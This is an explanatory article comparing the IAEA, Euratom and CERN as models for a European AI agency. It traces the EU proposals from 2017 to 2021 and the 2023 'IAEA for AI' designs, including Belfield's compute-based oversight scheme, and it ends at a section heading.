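# Proposals for a European AI agency modelled on the IAEA, and Europe's place in the AI race with the United States and China

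## The nuclear bodies that serve as models: the IAEA, Euratom and CERN

A European AI agency is a proposed public body through which European states would act together on artificial intelligence. Researchers, parliamentarians and governments have proposed versions of it since 2017, many of which draw on institutions that states built for nuclear science in the 1950s. Some proposals are modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and would have the new body set safety standards and send inspectors. Others are modelled on CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, and would have European states pool money and computing power so that Europe can develop AI alongside the United States and China. Whether European states should run a common AI body at all is a separate decision from whether that body should inspect AI or build it.

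Strong AI, now more commonly called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, however close they are to AGI. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run a model. They measure it in specialised chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP), and can convert one measure into the other. For example, 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days if they ran continuously. Compute matters to both designs because a joint laboratory would have to buy a great deal of it, and because it seems to be the part of AI that an inspector could most easily count.

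### The IAEA and its double task

The IAEA was created after an earlier attempt at international control of nuclear technology failed. *Going Nuclear*, an essay by Backovsky and Bryson on what AI governance could learn from nuclear governance, recounts that the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in 1946. The United States put the Baruch plan before it, which would have limited the development of nuclear weapons and technology, but the Soviet Union vetoed the plan. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a more limited arrangement. Countries with nuclear technology would share it for civilian use, and an international agency would check that nobody used this help to build bombs. The Statute of the IAEA (1956) came into force on 29 July 1957.

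Article II of the IAEA's Statute directs the agency to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance furthers no military purpose. Under the drafters' plan, a government that wanted help with a reactor would apply to the agency for materials or equipment, and in return would promise to keep the project peaceful and let inspectors in. The drafters also planned depots where members would leave fissionable material for the agency to pass on to others, but this plan was mostly not carried out. The agency's inspection work grew instead, especially after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material.

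A Board of Governors from 35 states runs the IAEA between the yearly meetings of the full membership. The General Conference of all members elects 22 of them by region. The outgoing Board picks the rest from the countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", with a rule that guarantees every region a seat. The leading nuclear states therefore always have seats on the Board, but each governor has one vote, most decisions need a simple majority, and nobody has a veto. The Board appoints a Director General for four years, with the General Conference's approval, and the Statute forbids the Director General and staff to take instructions from any government. Backovsky and Bryson think this independence is the main reason for the agency's success. They cite 2003, when Director General Mohamed ElBaradei told the UN Security Council, against the American position, that his inspectors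 had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

### Safeguards, step by step

The IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspections is called safeguards. It begins with an agreement between the agency and a state. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. The state accepts safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities, for the sole purpose of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. In return, the agency must protect commercial secrets, request only the information it needs, and avoid hampering the state's economic development. The state can also keep especially sensitive designs on its own premises and have inspectors read them there.

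The state then files an initial report on the type and quantity of its nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies that the report is correct and complete, as the Arms Control Association explains. The state must also keep national accounts of the material and give the agency design information on its facilities. For a new plant, preliminary information is due as soon as the state decides to build or authorise it, according to the IAEA's Safeguards Glossary.

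Now the counting can start. The state's accounts divide nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones for which operators measure everything that goes in or out. For each zone and each period the sum is:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock by physical count

Suppose a plant opens the year with 500 kg, takes in 120 kg and ships 100 kg. The books should show 520 kg. If the physical count comes to 518 kg, then 2 kg are unaccounted for, and the agency has to judge whether measurement error explains the gap. Its technical conclusion for each zone states the amount unaccounted for and the limits of that figure's accuracy.

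Inspectors verify the operator's figures by comparing records with reports, checking the stock, taking environmental samples and installing seals and cameras, according to the IAEA's overview of its safeguards. The glossary lists ways they might be deceived, including dummy fuel assemblies in place of real ones, invented shipments and material borrowed from another site during the inspection. This is why they use seals and cameras, which cover the time between visits. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, kept nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras running and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

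When IAEA inspectors find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The IAEA's own penalties are mild. The Board can stop assistance and ask for materials back, and the General Conference can suspend a persistent offender's membership rights. Only the Security Council, where five states hold a veto, can impose sanctions that bind every country.

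The template agreement gives the Board one strong power, which is to report a state simply because the agency cannot confirm that all the safeguarded material is still in peaceful use. Nobody has to prove that a bomb programme exists, and a government gains no legal protection by withholding information from inspectors.

### Why a countable material makes inspection possible

To judge how much missing material is too much, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses during manufacture. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, in which that isotope makes up at least 20 percent of the uranium. Below 20 percent, it is 75 kg of uranium-235, because a bomb-maker would still have to enrich the material further.

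The agency also estimates how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb components: seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months for plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency uses these times to decide how quickly it must be able to detect a theft, and therefore how often it needs to inspect.

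Nuclear material is unusually easy to account for. Instruments can measure how much there is, and making more plutonium takes a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which are hard to hide. A bomb needs kilograms of material, so inspectors can tolerate small errors. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. In 2023 a dispute arose over whether inspectors could track chips or data centres instead, as they do uranium.

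Even for uranium and plutonium, the thresholds are open to dispute. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the thresholds for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to roughly 1 kg. If that is right, a state could divert enough material for several bombs without reaching the threshold the IAEA uses to plan inspections. Measurement error is also a problem at large plants. If a plant handled 800 kg of plutonium a year with an uncertainty of 1 percent, its accounts alone could not show whether a full significant quantity had gone missing. These are serious objections to where the IAEA draws the line, but they still assume a material that can be weighed.

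A deeper weakness is that accountancy covers only what a state has declared. In the early 1990s inspectors found undeclared material and activities in some states that had full agreements with the agency. The IAEA responded with a programme to check whether declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 it adopted a model Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites in states that accept it.

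Inspectors can lose access, as they have in Iran. Before the American strikes of June 2025, the IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent at approximately 440 kg, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*. That is about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites since the strikes. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, reported that at the Board's November 2026 meeting the United States, Britain, France and Germany complained of a year and a half without knowledge of the stockpile. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant.

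Iran also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is. The world has a fairly exact figure for Iran's uranium because inspectors were there to count it, but since they lost access, the Board has been able to do little more than press Tehran.

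IAEA safeguards are also lightest for the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States accept safeguards voluntarily, and the IAEA's conclusions for them cover only "selected facilities". The agency never had the job of restraining the countries that were ahead, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that an AI version would restrain the United States and China.

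### Euratom, the inspectorate Europe already has

European states have run their own nuclear inspectorate for more than sixty years. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957, and it took effect the following year. Its purpose was primarily industrial. Article 1 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) sets the Community the task of creating conditions for "the speedy establishment and growth of nuclear industries". Under Article 2, it is also responsible for research, safety standards, investment, fuel supply, a common market and the supervision of nuclear materials.

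Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty also makes the Community the owner of special fissile materials, roughly plutonium and enriched uranium, that come under its safeguards. A power company that buys enriched fuel therefore does not strictly own it. But Article 87 gives whoever has properly acquired the material an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to obligations that include accepting safeguards.

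A separate office, the Euratom Supply Agency, oversees the supply of nuclear materials. Article 52 of the Euratom Treaty (European Union, 2016) prohibits practices that would secure some users a privileged position, and gives the agency a right of option on ores and fissile materials produced in member states. Only the agency can sign contracts to supply these materials within the EU, and it may refuse to sign. Companies can challenge a refusal before the European Commission. The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency* notes that in the few appeals so far, the Commission has upheld the agency's decision. Of the bodies that AI proposals use as models, this is the only one that helps decide who gets a scarce input. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an office that countersigned every large purchase of chips.

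The Commission carries out Euratom's inspections. Article 77 of the treaty requires it to ensure that nobody diverts civil nuclear material from its declared use (European Commission, 2025). Euratom deals with companies directly, whereas the IAEA deals with governments. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Factsheet Euratom Safeguards Inspections*, written while Britain was still a member, describes how each installation sends Euratom its "basic technical characteristics", including how it keeps track of its material, and inspectors then verify them on site. Under Article 83, the Commission can punish an operator by issuing a warning, withdrawing assistance, taking back nuclear material or, together with the national government, putting the company under outside administration for up to four months. The IAEA has no comparable power over companies. Euratom does not inspect material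 in military use, such as French warheads.

Both inspectorates visit the same European plants. Euratom's safeguards predate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its members did not want to start again, so the Community became a party to their agreement with the IAEA. The preamble, which the Latvian legal database Likumi.lv reproduces, notes the Community's express authority to take on such obligations. Separate agreements cover France and the United Kingdom, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Euratom keeps the detailed accounts and inspects the operators, while the IAEA checks the result independently and draws its own conclusion for the rest of the world. The IAEA's *Agreement Reached on Integrated Safeguards in European Union* (2010) announced a further step, integrated safeguards, for EU states without nuclear weapons. These allow the IAEA to inspect some facilities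 less intensively once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. A regional inspectorate and a global one can evidently coexist, at least where the governments involved are fairly open with each other.

Euratom was also meant to do research. Article 8 of the treaty provides for a Joint Nuclear Research Centre, and Article 5 tells the Commission to discourage "unnecessary duplication" among national programmes, which is the argument for pooling research. But the Council of ministers must approve each Community research programme unanimously, for at most five years at a time, so a single government can block it. The centre is now the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and part of its work supports the inspectors. Its *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* (2026) presents a tool for reviewing surveillance footage that cuts the number of events people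 must check by hand by 98 percent.

### CERN, the joint laboratory

CERN is a shared research laboratory and, unlike the IAEA and Euratom, has no inspectors. Twelve European states signed its founding Convention in 1953, and it was established in September 1954, when enough of them had ratified it. The next particle accelerator cost more than any one European country wanted to pay, and the United States was building bigger ones. The founders agreed to pay for the machines together and let physicists from every member state use them. The largest so far is the Large Hadron Collider, a ring 27 kilometres around, where physicists found the Higgs boson in 2012.

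The Convention limits CERN to research of "a pure scientific and fundamental character", bars it from military work, and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. CERN is governed by a Council, which decides the scientific programme and the budget. Each member state may send two delegates and has one vote. Every three years the Council sets each state's share of the budget based on its average net national income over the latest three years on record, so Germany pays many times what a small member pays but has the same vote.

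The Convention gives CERN no power to regulate, so it cannot license accelerators in other countries, set rules for them or shut them down. It influences physics elsewhere by having the best accelerator.

Comparisons with CERN often leave out the fact that it does not compete commercially. Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web there in 1989, and in 1993 CERN released the software for anyone to use free of charge. That was natural for a physics laboratory, but a laboratory meant to keep Europe level with American and Chinese companies would have to decide whether to give its models away too. The designs for a CERN for AI that appeared in 2024 and early 2025 had to include a position on this question.

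### Watchdog or laboratory

A watchdog needs the right to enter other people's facilities, a standard to check their work against, and somebody to report to who can act. A joint laboratory needs money, staff, machines and an agreement on who may use the results. Because these requirements differ, an organisation can be excellent at one of these jobs and unable to do the other.

The IAEA's Statute allows it to carry out operations useful for research and to acquire its own facilities, and Backovsky and Bryson rightly praise its laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria. But the agency uses its laboratories to analyse samples and help member states. It sells no reactors and does not compete with anyone in developing technology. The countries that lead in nuclear technology got there through national programmes, several of which were well under way before the agency existed. A faithful European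 copy of the IAEA might give public officials a close knowledge of AI models and some say over them, but it would not by itself make Europe competitive, because it would add no models, chips or data centres.

Euratom shows that one treaty can cover both development and inspection. But a body that both builds and inspects AI would have to inspect itself. The IAEA's drafters saw this problem even for the agency's own modest operations, and the Statute requires its inspectors to examine those too.

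| Body | What it does | What it does not do |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Promotes civilian nuclear technology, verifies states' declarations, reports breaches to the UN Security Council | Build technology to compete with anyone, impose binding sanctions, inspect all sites in nuclear-weapon states |
| Euratom | Owns civil fissile material, controls supply contracts, inspects and can penalise operators, funds joint research | Inspect material in military use, start a research programme without unanimous consent |
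| CERN | Builds and runs shared research machines, publishes the results | Inspect, license or regulate anyone, do military work, keep its findings for its members |

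## 2017 to 2021: the first proposals for a European AI agency and a European AI laboratory

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to consider a "European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence". The request was part of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution largely about who should pay when a robot causes damage. Parliament cannot introduce EU laws itself, but it can ask the Commission to propose them. An EU agency is set up by EU law and has its own legal personality, budget and staff, separate from the Commission.

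The agency's main job would be to give public authorities technical, ethical and regulatory expertise. Its staff of regulators and outside experts would monitor how different industries used robots, identify standards for good practice and recommend new rules where needed. Members also asked the Commission to consider whether the agency should run a register of advanced robots. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) argue in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that a register would be useful because any records suppliers kept of the autonomous systems they had sold were not public, and because a common numbering system would make safety recalls easier, as it does for cars.

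Members did not ask for inspectors or penalties. Their suggested definition of a smart robot required "at least a minor physical support", so a register based on it would have left out programs that run only on a server, such as chatbots. They noted that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, but most of the resolution deals with machines such as self-driving cars, drones, care robots and surgical robots.

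EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) gives the vote as 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions, while the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, an online summary, gives it as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions. The majority was large on either count, but the vote did not bind the Commission, which only had to state its reasons if it refused. According to Stahl and colleagues, the Commission replied that it did not consider a new agency necessary and proposed a high-level advisory body instead. This became the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which wrote the EU's ethics guidelines of April 2019.

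### Parliament drops its own request

Parliament repeated its call for an agency in a 2019 resolution on industrial policy (Stix, 2021, *Foundations for the future*). In spring 2020 Ibán García del Blanco, a Spanish Socialist, drafted a third resolution, on the ethics of AI, which defined the agency's role more clearly. High-risk AI would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements. The agency would set the criteria, and national authorities would carry out or verify the checks. Parltrack's *32 Amendments of Daniel BUDA related to 2020/2012(INL)* preserves the draft's list of the agency's main tasks, which were to supervise the application of a new EU regulation, issue guidance, coordinate the national authorities, develop a European certificate of ethical compliance and keep in touch with companies and civil society.

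At a meeting of the Legal Affairs Committee on 12 May 2020, the centre-right European People's Party, the liberal Renew Europe and two groups further to the right all questioned the need for a new agency, according to Agence Europe's *Idea of a European artificial intelligence agency is controversial in European Parliament* (2020). García del Blanco offered to revise his text but did not want colleagues to drop the agency just to save money. Daniel Buda, a Romanian member of the European People's Party, proposed deleting the section on the agency and having the Commission develop the certificate. Stéphane Séjourné, a French liberal, proposed assessing whether an existing European body could do the work, in an amendment that Parltrack also records.

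The committee's final text came close to Séjourné's position. The European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), dated 8 October, replaced the heading "A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence" with "Coordination at Union level" and assigned the agency's tasks to "the Commission and/or any relevant institutions, bodies, offices and agencies" that the EU might designate. The committee asked the Commission to find the best structure and gave examples of existing bodies, including the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Ombudsman. It also suggested a centre of expertise to bring together researchers, industry and consumer groups. The report kept the certificate, which national authorities would issue and public bodies could require when buying high-risk AI.

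Parliament adopted the resolution on 20 October by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The draft had called for a European AI agency, but the final text only leaves room for one.

### SHERPA's terms of reference

Ten days after that vote, SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI and big data, completed a much more detailed design. Its terms of reference for a European Agency for AI set out the agency's purpose, tasks and organisation.

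The SHERPA team first took its draft to the project's stakeholder board, a standing group of about 30 people from industry, civil society, policy and research. Thirteen of them met online on 23 March 2020 and discussed, among other things, whether Europe needed a new regulator at all. Five experts took part in a focus group in June. The team then compared the draft with the remits of existing EU bodies, interviewed ten experts in August and September, and invited a final round of comments. This was a reasonable way to find gaps in the design, but it could not show whether governments would pay for the agency or companies would cooperate with it.

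The final version lists 13 tasks. The agency would recommend changes to EU law, identify red lines for uses of AI that violate human rights, write guidance and set benchmarks for enforcement. It would develop common criteria for assessing and certifying AI systems, help coordinate the national authorities and run an alert system to warn them of risks to life and health. It would also promote regulatory sandboxes, in which developers test new systems under a regulator's supervision, and argue for the EU's approach in bodies such as the UN and the OECD.

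A Management Board would control the agency's work programme and budget and adopt its opinions and guidelines. Parliament, the Commission and the Council, which represents national governments, would appoint the members for four years, renewable once. The Commission would also have a non-voting representative on the board. An Executive Board would draft opinions, and an Executive Director would run the agency day to day. Separate committees would handle scientific questions, the concerns of industry and civil society, and risk assessment, and a network would link the agency to national authorities and other EU bodies. SHERPA's November 2020 briefing *A European Agency for AI* adds that Parliament should evaluate the agency every five years with an outside expert's help, and could propose abolishing it if it no longer served its purpose.

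The proposed agency could advise, recommend and coordinate, but it could not make binding rules. Stahl and colleagues, whose article grew out of the project, say one of the main arguments for a truly independent regulator is that it could demand access to the technical details of algorithms. None of the agency's 13 tasks includes that right, however, so a company could have refused to explain its model to the agency with little risk.

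This is partly because of the bodies that the SHERPA team took as models: the Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, the Fundamental Rights Agency, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Several of these mostly advise or coordinate authorities that already have powers. That suits a field with established national regulators, but according to Stahl and colleagues, no EU country had a regulator specifically for AI in June 2021. The agency would have depended on national authorities that governments had yet to set up or put in charge of AI.

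### Four kinds of agency

A year after SHERPA's proposal, Charlotte Stix, then at Eindhoven University of Technology, asked what kinds of AI institution a government could build. She sorted the choices by purpose (what the institution is meant to do), geography (who belongs to it and where its authority applies) and capacity (its staff and technical equipment). She thought it "not unlikely" that the EU would have an AI agency within ten years, and used one as her running example without recommending a particular version.

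As a coordinator, the agency would have the 27 EU countries as founding members and help them consistently apply the AI Act, the AI regulation the Commission had proposed that April. It might link the national supervisors, or only the bodies that test AI systems before sale. Stix thought a narrow remit would work best, because a coordinator with too many topics has too few resources for each, and one with 27 members may react slowly in a crisis. She also warned that coordination is never quite neutral, since the members with the most resources tend to set the common position.

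The agency could instead be an analyser. It might compile data on how the AI Act was working and recommend changes, such as more testing bodies if assessments were running late. Alternatively, it could answer requests from the Commission and national governments, although it would then be less likely to find problems they had not thought of. Stix also described an observatory that would measure and eventually forecast progress in AI and map its inputs, including compute.

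Her third version, the developer, would develop policy rather than AI models. It would monitor the technology independently and propose new types of system for the AI Act's high-risk list. Stix wanted such a body to have a mandate that outlasts election cycles. She acknowledged that this is hard to achieve, as several governments had tried appointing commissioners to speak for future generations and most of these attempts failed after a short time.

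The investigator role comes closest to that of a watchdog. In Stix's proposal, the agency would check that the private companies assessing AI products all apply equally high standards. It could act on complaints or open investigations itself. Its effectiveness would depend largely on whether it had a legal right to internal documents or had to rely on what companies chose to hand over. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the agency could punish offenders or leave that to another body. An agency could combine several of these roles, and one that both wrote the rules and investigated breaches would know what compliance requires. Stix also saw the appeal of a network of smaller institutions, which might adapt faster than one large one.

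She saw a tension over geography that recurs in later proposals. Countries that share a view of AI can pool their efforts and gain influence, but their institution may drown out other countries' views, and outsiders may feel forced to join on terms that do not suit them. Without cooperation, countries may end up with overlapping or conflicting rules.

Stix's argument about capacity has held up especially well. An agency that cannot run its own tests has to ask the companies it oversees what is technically possible, which gives those companies considerable influence over the rules. She therefore wanted public institutions to have compute, data and testing facilities, and technical, legal and social-science staff to use them. The agency described in SHERPA's terms of reference would have had a scientific committee, but testing AI models itself was not among its 13 tasks.

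None of these early proposals cited the IAEA as a model, though people often confuse them with the later idea of an IAEA for AI. The 2017 resolution named no existing agency as a template, and SHERPA used ordinary EU bodies as its templates. Stix compared her investigator with the European Court of Auditors, the European Ombudsman and the inspectors general who audit American federal agencies. Like the IAEA, her investigator would check whether others keep to agreed rules. But it would oversee companies inside one legal system, as Euratom does, where courts can enforce a decision. The nuclear comparison became prominent only in 2023, when concern had moved from robots and biased algorithms to the most powerful AI models.

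### The laboratory: Marcus, ELLIS and CLAIRE

The idea of a joint laboratory had a nuclear-age model, CERN, from the start. In July 2017 the American psychologist and AI researcher Gary Marcus called for a CERN for AI in an essay in the *New York Times*. He thought AI research had stalled because university groups were too small for the hardest problems and companies had too little reason to work on them. He wanted a large international project with a clear goal, such as teaching machines to read and understand text, and with results that everyone could use. He admired CERN for sharing its discoveries, and his proposal was not meant to help Europe catch up with anyone.

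In April 2018 a group of leading machine-learning scientists published an open letter proposing ELLIS, a European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. They warned that Europe was falling behind. They said that most of the top laboratories and the best places to do a doctorate were in North America, that investment there and in China was much larger, and that American technology companies were hiring many of Europe's best people. The proposed institute would have major sites in a few countries, where outstanding researchers could work together and stay in close contact with industry.

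Two months later another group launched CLAIRE, the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe. Its founders wanted it to cover all of AI, including the older methods based on logic and explicit knowledge, whereas ELLIS concentrated on machine learning. They proposed a network of research centres across Europe with a central hub, which would have computing facilities on the scale of a large technology company's. They compared this hub with CERN.

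The two groups proposed different designs but agreed that Europe educated many good AI researchers and then scattered them among universities and national programmes, so few places had enough researchers or money to compete with the big American laboratories. This was a plausible explanation for why talented people left, but a weaker one for Europe's position as a whole, because researchers who moved to American companies gained higher salaries, more data and more computing power as well as better colleagues. A network could improve contact between research groups without giving any of them the resources of a large company.

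In practice, both initiatives grew as networks. ELLIS set up research units at existing universities and institutes, and CLAIRE connected existing laboratories. SHERPA suggested CLAIRE as a place to find experts for its proposed agency. Neither initiative became a treaty organisation like CERN, with one budget and one big machine. More detailed, costed plans for such a laboratory followed in 2024 and early 2025.

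### The Coordinated Plan of 2018

The EU tried to address this scattered effort mainly through the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence, which the Commission drew up with national governments and published in December 2018. The plan encouraged every EU country to adopt a national AI strategy by mid-2019, with planned investment and concrete measures. The Commission hoped that public and private investment in AI across the EU would reach €20 billion a year over the following decade. The plan also included support for networks of research centres and shared sites for testing AI.

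The plan was a voluntary policy document, so a government that wrote a weak strategy or missed the investment goal broke no law. Stix describes coordination under the plan as aligning national strategies, pooling resources and strengthening links between countries. When the Commission reviewed the plan in 2021, it identified the measures that countries had not yet put in place.

Voluntary coordination appealed to governments because they kept control of their research money and did not have to agree on where to build a single laboratory. It also avoided the unanimity rule that can hold up Euratom's research programmes. But no European body could pool the national budgets and spend them on one very large project. The Coordinated Plan mostly offered cooperation, although ELLIS and CLAIRE had also asked for concentrated resources.

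### A board instead of an agency

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, which would create a European Artificial Intelligence Board but no AI agency. The Commission would chair the board, and its members would be the national supervisory authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor. The board would share good practice, encourage countries to apply the law in similar ways and issue opinions and recommendations. The Commission expected the board to need five full-time staff.

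In its reply to Parliament's 2017 request, the Commission saw no need for an agency. Its White Paper on AI of February 2020 outlined a network of national authorities that would add to existing expertise and help the authorities already supervising particular sectors. The approach resembled the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce and a European board coordinates. In the 2021 draft, the Commission said the new board was meant to ensure a "smooth, effective and harmonised" implementation of the law. These documents explain why the Commission preferred a network, but they do not compare a board with an agency in detail.

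The preference was defensible because medical regulators know medical devices and financial regulators know banks, so an AI agency could easily have duplicated their work. Stahl and colleagues also list the risks that a new regulator would fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, keep expanding its remit or burden small companies. Parliament's final resolution of October 2020 had removed much of the political pressure for an agency. But France had called for an EU-level regulator, and the White Paper itself warned that different national approaches could fragment the European market.

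Stahl and colleagues compared the proposed board with SHERPA's agency task by task. They judged that the board's mandate clearly covered six of the agency's 13 tasks, partly covered two and could be read to include three more. Only the enforcement benchmarks and the alert system were missing. The board's duties were therefore closer to the agency's than the difference in name suggests, but it was much less independent, because the Commission would chair it, prepare its agenda and provide its administrative support. Stahl and colleagues recommended making the board more independent of the Commission, widening its remit and giving scientists and civil society permanent places in its committees.

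Unlike the European Data Protection Board, which can settle some disputes between national authorities with binding decisions, the proposed AI board could only give advice. With five staff, it would have had little chance of testing a large AI model itself, the capacity Stix thought public institutions most needed. The EU later gave much of that work to the AI Office, a new department inside the Commission.

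## 2023: the proposal for an IAEA for AI, and whether the analogy holds

In April 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gary Marcus and the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel proposed an International Agency for AI in *The Economist*. Marcus later quoted the proposal in *A CERN for AI and the Global Governance*. It called for a "global, neutral, non-profit" body to look for "governance and technical solutions" to keep AI safe and peaceful. According to The Decoder's *Researchers and Google CEO call for global regulation of AI*, the two wanted the agency to deal with misinformation, election interference, the design of new toxins, privacy and fairness. Their main precedent was the IAEA, which has the right to inspect. They also mentioned a milder precedent, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that advises governments.

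The idea reached the US Senate in May. Marcus recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told him just before a hearing that he supported the idea. Marcus replied that he should tell the senators, and to Marcus's surprise Altman did. On 22 May Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published their own version, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than even AGI. An international authority would oversee any project above a certain level of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed and secured their models. Tracking compute and energy use would help it find these projects. Before any international agency existed, companies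 could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could follow.

OpenAI's founders wanted to exempt everything below the threshold from licences and audits, and they thought the models then on sale were about as risky as other internet technologies. Their proposal would therefore have put no new burden on OpenAI's products at the time.

At a press briefing in June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said he would favour an agency inspired by the IAEA. He praised the IAEA as a solid institution based on knowledge, with some regulatory functions, but stressed that only member states could create an equivalent for AI (United Nations transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). In July, at the Security Council's first debate on AI, Guterres (2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*) welcomed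 calls for a new UN body and offered three models for it: the IAEA, the civil aviation organisation and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research but does not carry out inspections. He also said AI differs from nuclear material in three ways: powerful models were already available to the public, AI tools can cross borders almost without trace, and private companies lead the field.

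People used the phrase "IAEA for AI" to mean anything from a scientific panel to an inspectorate that could halt a company's work. Nobody had yet explained what the inspectors would count or who would act on their findings.

### Belfield's four institutions

A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) set out a detailed design for four institutions that would reinforce one another. Haydn Belfield, then at Cambridge, assumed that frontier models would keep improving mainly because developers trained them on more compute. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-2's, and he thought another jump of that size was possible by 2030. A run that large would need five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, so regulators would have only five to ten companies to watch.

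The first institution is national regulation that becomes stricter as training runs get larger. A company planning a run above a set amount of compute would have to notify its government, and later submit a risk assessment or even obtain approval. It would also have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Data centres would report how customers used their chips, and auditors could check the reports. Independent testers would examine the finished model, and a regulator could delay its release. Belfield uses compute as the trigger because developers have to plan it before training, but often learn what a model can do only afterwards.

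An International AI Agency would harmonise these national rules and check that countries applied them. Like the IAEA, it would both spread the benefits of the technology and guard against its dangers. Belfield expected it to grow out of the government institutes that test AI models and the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023. The institutes would agree on methods for testing new models, and the summits would turn those methods into common standards. The agency would then check whether companies kept their published promises, monitor chips remotely and finally try out inspections at the largest data centres. A rival design by Trager and colleagues (2023) would certify whole countries, as aviation regulators do, and leave governments to regulate their own firms.

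The agency's leverage would come from a Secure Chips Agreement. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts exports of nuclear material and processing equipment to states that accept IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's agreement, members would likewise sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that the AI agency found compliant. They would start with a registry of chips, which might require reports from only six companies: NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. They would then add random audits, followed by chips with built-in controls. Some of these chips could confirm their location or stop working unless somebody renewed their authorisation. The most important participants would be the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

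Finally, the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together. Belfield rejects CERN as a close parallel, because CERN's physics has little military use and rivals can safely share it. He prefers the comparison with the F-35 fighter, an American-led programme that allies help pay for. The partners would build one cluster as a pilot and add larger ones if it succeeded. They might eventually reserve the newest chips for the project, so that nearly all the largest training runs took place there. Belfield ranks this project against private and purely national ones on seven properties. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to an open debate.

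Europe would have a modest role in this plan. The clusters would be in the United States under American security, and Washington would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting its partners. European governments would help pay and get access to the models, but would not control how the models are developed.

Belfield's plan built on American reporting rules from a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Belfield also concedes that his scenarios would be much less compelling if algorithms improved greatly or developers learned to train large models across scattered sites.

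### Standards and accounting

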